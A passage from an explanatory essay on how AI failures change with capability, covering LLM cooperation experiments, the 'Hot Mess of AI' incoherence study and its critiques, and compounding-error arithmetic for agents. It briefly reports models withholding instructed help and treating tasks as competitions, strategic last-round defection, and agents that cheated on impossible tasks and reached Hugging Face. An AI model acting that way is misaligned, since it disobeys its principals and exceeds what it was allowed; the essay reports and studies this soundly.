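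OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over time, falling from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3. Switching on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference, lowering cooperation from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. Google's newer models should not have become so much more cooperative if capability alone made models selfish. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

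The gap between the extremes is partly due to the study's design. The smaller models played against one another and against fixed strategies, while the nine most advanced models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, with only one trial per combination. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected, so its overall cooperation rate depends heavily on its partners. The trends among the smaller models are safer to compare.

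A high cooperation rate can also mislead. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds of a ten-round game and never in the tenth, as a clever selfish player would if it knew which round was last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth round. Affonso cannot tell whether it was following something like a value or just did not consider that the game was ending.

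*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that how much Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated also depended on their partner. Their cooperation scores averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. Most of the older reasoning models in Li and Shirado's single-round game refused to give even though they knew nothing about their partners. The newer models seem better at telling when cooperation benefits them, which makes them good partners for each other and hard to exploit.

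In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents were instructed to cooperate and lost nothing by helping, but some more capable models still helped less than weaker ones. In their private reasoning, they often treated the task as a competition, though nobody had set one up. Withholding help counts as an error by the definition used here because the agents failed to follow their own instructions, even if the choice looked deliberate. An observer who saw only the withheld help would suspect rivalry.

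The experimenters separated models that could not cooperate from models that could but did not. Explicit protocols helped the first group, and even tiny rewards for cooperating helped the second. As a model becomes more capable, it may move from the first group to the second without becoming any more useful to the other models.

### Steady mistakes and erratic ones

If models failed less by error and more by conflict as they became more capable, their failures should look increasingly purposeful. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this with individual models in *The Hot Mess of AI* and concluded that failures on long, hard tasks look mostly erratic. The idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that an AI system could be dangerous without pursuing any consistent goal, just as people are often inconsistent and undermine their own plans.

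Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts. Bias measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. For numerical answers with squared errors,

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose that the right answer is 10 and a model answers four times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance's share of the error |
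|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they use a probability-based version of the formula. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question or task.

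Variance's share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, and difficulty could explain part of this, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still more erratic, although both halves were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with size, but the data were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which means their ability to head for the right point improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

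Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, because a more capable model would then pursue the wrong target more reliably. OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack, that training had sometimes accidentally reinforced cheating, fits this exception.

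Bias can also occur without a conflicting goal. KataGo misjudged rings in game after game, so its mistake was almost pure bias, but it had no hidden goal of losing. Separating bias from variance therefore separates repeatable failures from unrepeatable ones, which is not quite the same as separating conflict from error. The distinction is still useful for teams, because averaging nine independent attempts cuts the variance to a ninth but leaves the bias unchanged.

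### What the measure leaves out

Soon after publication, LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure ignores how often a model fails. A system that almost always achieved a harmful goal, with a few random slips, could score as highly incoherent. He also argued that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew larger, and that the results did not support conclusions about far more capable systems.

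Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the study was about what failures look like, not how often they happen. He expected measured trends to predict the failures of advanced systems better than thought experiments would. But he apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. The post now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, and the effect of longer tasks as the most robust finding.

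Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more specific problem in the multiple-choice results. If p is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer, and g is the share that give the correct answer, the score for a question is roughly

(1 − p) / (1 − g).

They ran invented sets of nine answers through the original code:

| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Incoherence score |
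|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that picks at random. This is odd for a measure of coherence, but it follows from the definition, because the first model's only mistake is a departure from its usual answer.

The effect on trends is more serious. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to each of 40 questions and answers another 20 correctly two thirds of the time. If it attempts each question once, it makes about 46.7 mistakes on average, of which 6.7, or 14 per cent, depart from its usual answer. A larger model always gets 5 of the 40 wrong and the other 35 right, and it answers the remaining 20 correctly eight times out of nine. It makes about 7.2 mistakes, of which 2.2 depart from its usual answer. The number of these departures has fallen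 by two thirds, but their share of all mistakes has risen from 14 to 31 per cent.

Graham and colleagues re-measured the original data with four common measures of inconsistency, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families. Larger models were therefore more consistent, even where a larger share of their remaining mistakes was erratic. This objection applies less to the finding about longer reasoning, because the shorter and longer halves had similar accuracy.

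That finding has a different weakness. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, some questions may allow more answers to look plausible after a long argument than after a short one, so longer reasoning would go with more varied answers whichever model was answering. The researchers showed that length and inconsistency go together on the same question, but not that length causes the inconsistency.

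Graham and colleagues also ran their own test, with 175 short questions that have clear answers or high stakes. They asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. The 16 leading chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. Current models can evidently hold a steady position on a short question, but a task with hundreds of steps gives them many more chances to drift.

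### Fewer errors per step, but more steps

People give better models longer tasks, and errors add up over an agent's steps just as they do along a chain of agents. The table assumes the errors are independent.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 39% |
| 0.2% | 50 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 250 | 39% |
| 0.2% | 500 | 63% |

An agent that is a fifth as likely to make an error at each step is much safer on the same task. But if its owner gives it a task ten times as long, it is more likely to make an error somewhere than the older agent was on the original task. A benchmark with tasks of fixed length would show only the improvement.

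If the agent notices and repairs 80 per cent of its errors, the chance that at least one error remains after 500 steps falls from 63 to about 18 per cent. But Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often cannot undo what it has done. For example, it cannot take back a payment it has sent.

The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of agents, from 3 pairs among three agents to 435 among 30. If each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful misunderstanding during a project, the chance of at least one rises from 0.3 to 35 per cent, again assuming the misunderstandings are independent. Better agents make larger teams worthwhile, so the risk added by team size may offset some of the gain in reliability.

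The same arithmetic applies to conflict. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of a damaging dispute in each dealing with a stranger. The chance of at least one dispute is 2 per cent over 20 dealings and 86 per cent over 2,000. Clifton and colleagues think advanced systems might learn to prove their claims and make binding promises. If that cut the risk per dealing to a tenth, the chance over 2,000 dealings would be 18 per cent, still nine times the chance over 20 dealings at the original risk. An agent could therefore become more likely to have a damaging dispute at some point, even if each dealing became less risky.

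Which kind of failure grows faster depends on where the agents work. Inside one company, tasks and teams can grow much larger while the agents keep the same owner, so errors will probably remain a large part of the problem. Training can reduce some of these errors. In one experiment with a newer Claude model, it almost closed the ethical gap between teams and single agents, though not in the news task. In an open market, each additional counterparty has its own aims and may be an attacker looking for a weakness. More capable agents are harder to fool on average, but more capable attackers will also search for their remaining flaws.

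Greater capability can also make an existing flaw more dangerous. Weaker agents would probably have failed the impossible tasks in OpenAI's July 2026 test and stopped, without reaching Hugging Face.
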